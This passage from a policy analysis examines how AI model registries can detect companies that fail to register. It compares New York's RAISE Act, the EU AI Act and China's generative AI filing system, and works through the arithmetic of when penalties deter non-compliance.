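They expect it to work best between businesses, since prosecuting everyone who uses a chatbot would waste public money. A phone maker or search company would require the developer to guarantee in the contract that its model was registered or didn't need to be. That guarantee resembles the signed statement described above, except that if it were false, the customer could also bring a claim against the developer. The customer would still have to take the developer's word, because customers can't measure training compute themselves.

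This approach would do nothing about abandoned runs or models that a company keeps for its own staff, because customers can't refuse a model they are never offered. To cover those, the law would have to require cloud companies to refuse to rent chips to a developer without a receipt for its notice of training. This would extend a check that Heim and colleagues suggested. A missing receipt could then delay a very expensive run, so the registry would have to issue receipts automatically and immediately. The requirement wouldn't affect developers with their own chips.

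Refusing service can also hurt people who have done nothing wrong. Hadfield and colleagues would, at a minimum, remove a developer from the registry if its disclosures were deceptive. If using the developer's model then became illegal overnight, a hospital whose software depended on it would have to switch that software off. A grace period would help. Registration could also become a licence to operate, which McKernon and colleagues say it should not be. To prevent that, the authority would have to accept every properly completed form, whatever it thought of the model.

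### China's filing system

China already combines registration with checks by the businesses that distribute AI services. Providers of generative AI services with "public opinion attributes" or the capacity for "social mobilisation" must register through their local internet regulator, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*. This duty does not depend on training compute. The rules date from August 2023 and added to an older filing system for algorithms. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a law firm's overview of Chinese AI rules, explains that the part of the older system covering synthetic media requires both the service provider and the company supplying its technology to file. The regulator may therefore hold two filings about one product, and if it has only one, it can look for the other.

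China has two lists for generative AI. Providers file their services with the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. If an app only calls a model that has already been filed, its operator registers the app with the local regulator. The national regulator's latest official notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), requires operators of apps already online to show which model they use, with its filing number or the app's own number, in a prominent place or on the product page. Any user can look for the number, so an omission can be found without searching the official list.

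By 31 October 2026, China's generative AI lists contained 1,245 services and 955 apps. Ten months earlier they contained 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). These figures count services and apps, not models or companies, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out.

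Enforcement became more visible in April 2026, when the Cyberspace Administration began a campaign against misuse of AI. The campaign targeted failure to file, along with weak content filters, poisoned training data and missing labels on AI-generated material. Yicai's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) describes the checks. The administration opened a channel for public complaints. Beijing's regulator combined self-checks by platforms with routine patrols and technical screening, and had offending apps removed. Guangdong's regulator used human reviewers, site visits and formal warnings. Huawei added a check of filings and labels to its app store review, so an unfiled service risks losing access to customers through that store.

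In the first phase, the regulators acted against more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents. This figure covers every kind of violation, and there is no published breakdown, so the number of missing filings is unknown. If one product in ten lacked a required filing, there were about 1,400 omissions, more than the number of services now on the national list. If the share was one in a hundred, the lists were much closer to complete.

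The pace of new entries gives some indirect evidence. The figures below are monthly averages worked out from the official totals.

| Period | New services per month | New apps per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 37 | 28 |
| January–February 2026 | 24 | 23 |
| March–August 2026 | 53 | 42 |
| September–October 2026 | 67 | 112 |

The campaign may have persuaded late companies to file. But generative AI use in China was also growing fast, with more than 700 million users by the end of June, and January and February include the Lunar New Year holiday. If the regulator published each product's launch date next to its filing date, outsiders could distinguish late filings for existing products from on-time filings for new ones.

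China's method suits products that reach the public through app stores. It reveals little about training runs, since a company can train a very large model for internal use without offering a public service. In New York or the EU, cloud marketplaces could run a similar check on released models by asking for a registration number before listing them.

### When a penalty deters

A company that knows it should file and cares only about money will do so if

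p × F > G

where p is the detection probability, F is everything the company pays if the regulator catches it, and G is what it gains by staying silent.

New York's penalty of $1,000 a day comes to $365,000 a year, which is 0.07 per cent of the law's $500 million revenue threshold and a much smaller share of the biggest companies' revenue. The office can also recover the company's unpaid share of the cost of administering the law.

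That share may be the larger sum. The state has budgeted $10.4 million for implementing the Act, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк усиливает контроль за ИИ*. If 12 developers split this equally, each would owe about $867,000 a year. The department has not necessarily chosen to recover the whole budget or to divide it equally, but the example gives an idea of the scale. A developer that stayed silent for a year would save $867,000, and if caught it would pay that amount plus $365,000. Silence would be the cheaper choice unless the chance of detection was above 70 per cent:

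867,000 ÷ (867,000 + 365,000) ≈ 0.70

It matters a good deal whether the Attorney General's larger penalties, of up to $1 million and then $3 million, also apply to a failure to file. They seem to, because they cover a large frontier developer that fails to "publish or transmit a compliant document" required under the same article, which includes the registration section. A disclosure statement is a document that a company has to send to the office. In the version on Public.Law, the registration section's own penalties are also "in addition to any other penalty or liability" under the Act. Governor Hochul seems to read the law this way too. Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) lists registration among the duties whose breach can lead to the larger fines, and cites her for the amounts.

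A company's lawyers could argue that only the daily penalty applies to a missing disclosure statement. The legislature wrote "transmit" for risk summaries but "file" for disclosure statements, and set a separate penalty for failing to file. The provisions for the larger penalties cite the sections on transparency and incident reports by number, but not the one on registration. The National Law Review's guide to the Act treats the daily penalty and the larger ones as distinct enforcement provisions, without deciding whether both can apply to the same missing statement. They probably can, mainly because of the words "in addition to any other penalty", but no court has considered the question. Adding "or file" to the Attorney General's section would remove the doubt.

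The table shows the difference for the same developer after one year of silence.

| What the developer pays if caught | Total | Detection probability needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| Daily penalty and unpaid share | $1.23 million | 70% |
| The same, plus $1 million | $2.23 million | 39% |
| The same, plus $3 million for a later violation | $4.23 million | 20% |

Once the list is public, a company with a famous model is almost certain to be caught if it fails to register, so even the smallest total penalty should be enough to deter it. But if hiding a secret project were worth $20 million to a company, New York's maximum penalty of $2.23 million for a first violation would not deter it even if detection were certain.

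The EU's maximum fine of 3 per cent of turnover would be €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. If not registering were worth €20 million to the company, that fine would deter it as long as the chance of detection were above about 7 per cent. But the Commission will rarely impose the maximum, and a fine of €30 million would deter the company only if the chance of detection were above about 67 per cent.

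McKernon and colleagues prefer fines based on turnover for this reason, because a fixed fine that would ruin a small academic team would be trivial for a large company. A regulator can also make detection more likely, for instance by requiring third-party reports, which work well for income tax. Neither change would deter a company that has never heard of the law.

### What New York and the EU could find

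The table shows the different strengths of the two laws, assuming that New York publishes its list in January 2027 as required and that both regulators make some effort to find omissions.

| Kind of omission | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| A company that has not heard of the law | Likely to come to light, because anyone can check the list | Likely, if the AI Office compares notifications with public databases |
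| A company that says it is below the threshold | Hard to settle unless the company cooperates | The AI Office can demand the figures and the Commission can designate the model |
| A late filing | Visible to anyone who saves copies of the list | Visible to the Commission |
| A second model from a known company | Not an omission, because the list is of developers | Possible to find through technical documentation |
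| A concealed training run | Only through a tip-off or by accident | Mainly through a tip-off |

New York relies on publicity to reveal omissions. Journalists, rivals and researchers can read the list, and with perhaps a dozen names on it, they should quickly notice if a well-known developer is missing. Without new legislation, DIGIT could add a good deal by asking for model names and identifiers on the form, publishing the date of each filing, and estimating coverage in its 2028 report. It would need the legislature's help to compel answers from companies that deny being covered, or to put a company on the list on its own initiative.

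The EU has the legal powers that New York lacks, and it can impose larger fines. But outsiders have no confirmed list of models with systemic risk that they could check, so finding omissions depends on the AI Office. A public list with an identifier for each pre-training run would let others help. The Commission could also report how many models it had added to the list itself, and how many providers had notified it only after a request for information.

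Both laws would probably miss a training run that a company carried out on its own chips and never announced. If companies had to register their runs, an undeclared run would count as an omission. If they also had to declare large groups of chips, the regulator could compare the declared runs with those chips. Each requirement depends on the other. A complete list of chips is of limited use if companies don't have to declare what they trained on them.

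### Objections to stronger registration

Every extra field on a form takes developers time, and McKernon and colleagues warn that detailed or frequent reporting could slow development or discourage companies from complying. They propose confirming entries twice a year, and think that quarterly reports, which the American government proposed in 2024, would add pressure without much useful information. The burden is small for a developer with revenue above $500 million. It would matter more if the legislature removed the revenue test to cover more models, because companies with few staff would then have to file the same forms. Companies also have to follow several overlapping state laws, and a shared form would save them more work than removing a few questions from New York's.

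Trade secrets are a better reason for caution. To protect them, McKernon and colleagues would keep most of the registry confidential and let the public look up only whether a particular model is registered. Someone with a list of candidates could still check each one, but couldn't see entries for models they hadn't thought of. The regulator could partly make up for this by publishing the total number of entries. If the total was 20, and a researcher looked up 18 models and found 12, she could estimate that there were 30 models, as in the earlier example, without seeing any confidential entries.

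A central record of the most powerful models would also attract thieves and foreign intelligence services. The most dangerous details are the locations of chips and the names of people with access to a model. The registry can show that a run exists without including either. Developers could keep the sensitive details and give the regulator only a hash of them, as in the proposals for monitoring data centres. The regulator could then use the hash to detect any later change to the details. Developers might still lose or destroy the originals, so the law would have to specify how long they must keep them.

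Some critics will worry more about the government than about hackers. Convergence Analysis' *AI Model Registries*, a separate 2024 review of existing laws, describes China's registry as mainly a tool for aligning algorithms with the Communist Party's political and social aims. Providers there have to respect "core socialist values" and avoid content the authorities prohibit, according to ABC Color. Other governments could use a registry for the same purpose if they had a list of what every developer is training and the power to have unregistered models removed.

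The proposals give these critics some grounds for suspicion. McKernon and colleagues deny that their registry is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but they list licensing, restrictions on access to powerful models, and compulsory off switches among its possible later uses. Infobae reports that New York is already considering emergency shutdown mechanisms. These policies may be sensible, but a developer that expects them has an extra reason not to register. A legislature could reduce this worry by setting statutory limits on how the regulator may use the entries, and by making entry automatic for anyone who files a complete form. It could also leave out refusal of service, which gives the state the most control and does little to expose unreleased models.

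The US federal government may prevent New York from going further. President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider an obstacle to a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the RAISE Act stands unless Congress overrides it or a court strikes it down. But each new duty would give the law's opponents another provision to challenge, and a developer that expected them to win might delay filing.

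Completeness alone is a good reason to have a national registry. McKernon and colleagues favour one because enforcement would be difficult below that level. It would also cover a company that trained a model in Texas and kept it out of New York. The 2023 federal reporting duty applied nationwide, but it rested on an executive order that the next president revoked, so a lasting version would need an act of Congress. If Congress instead overrode the state laws without creating a federal registry, New York's list would disappear.
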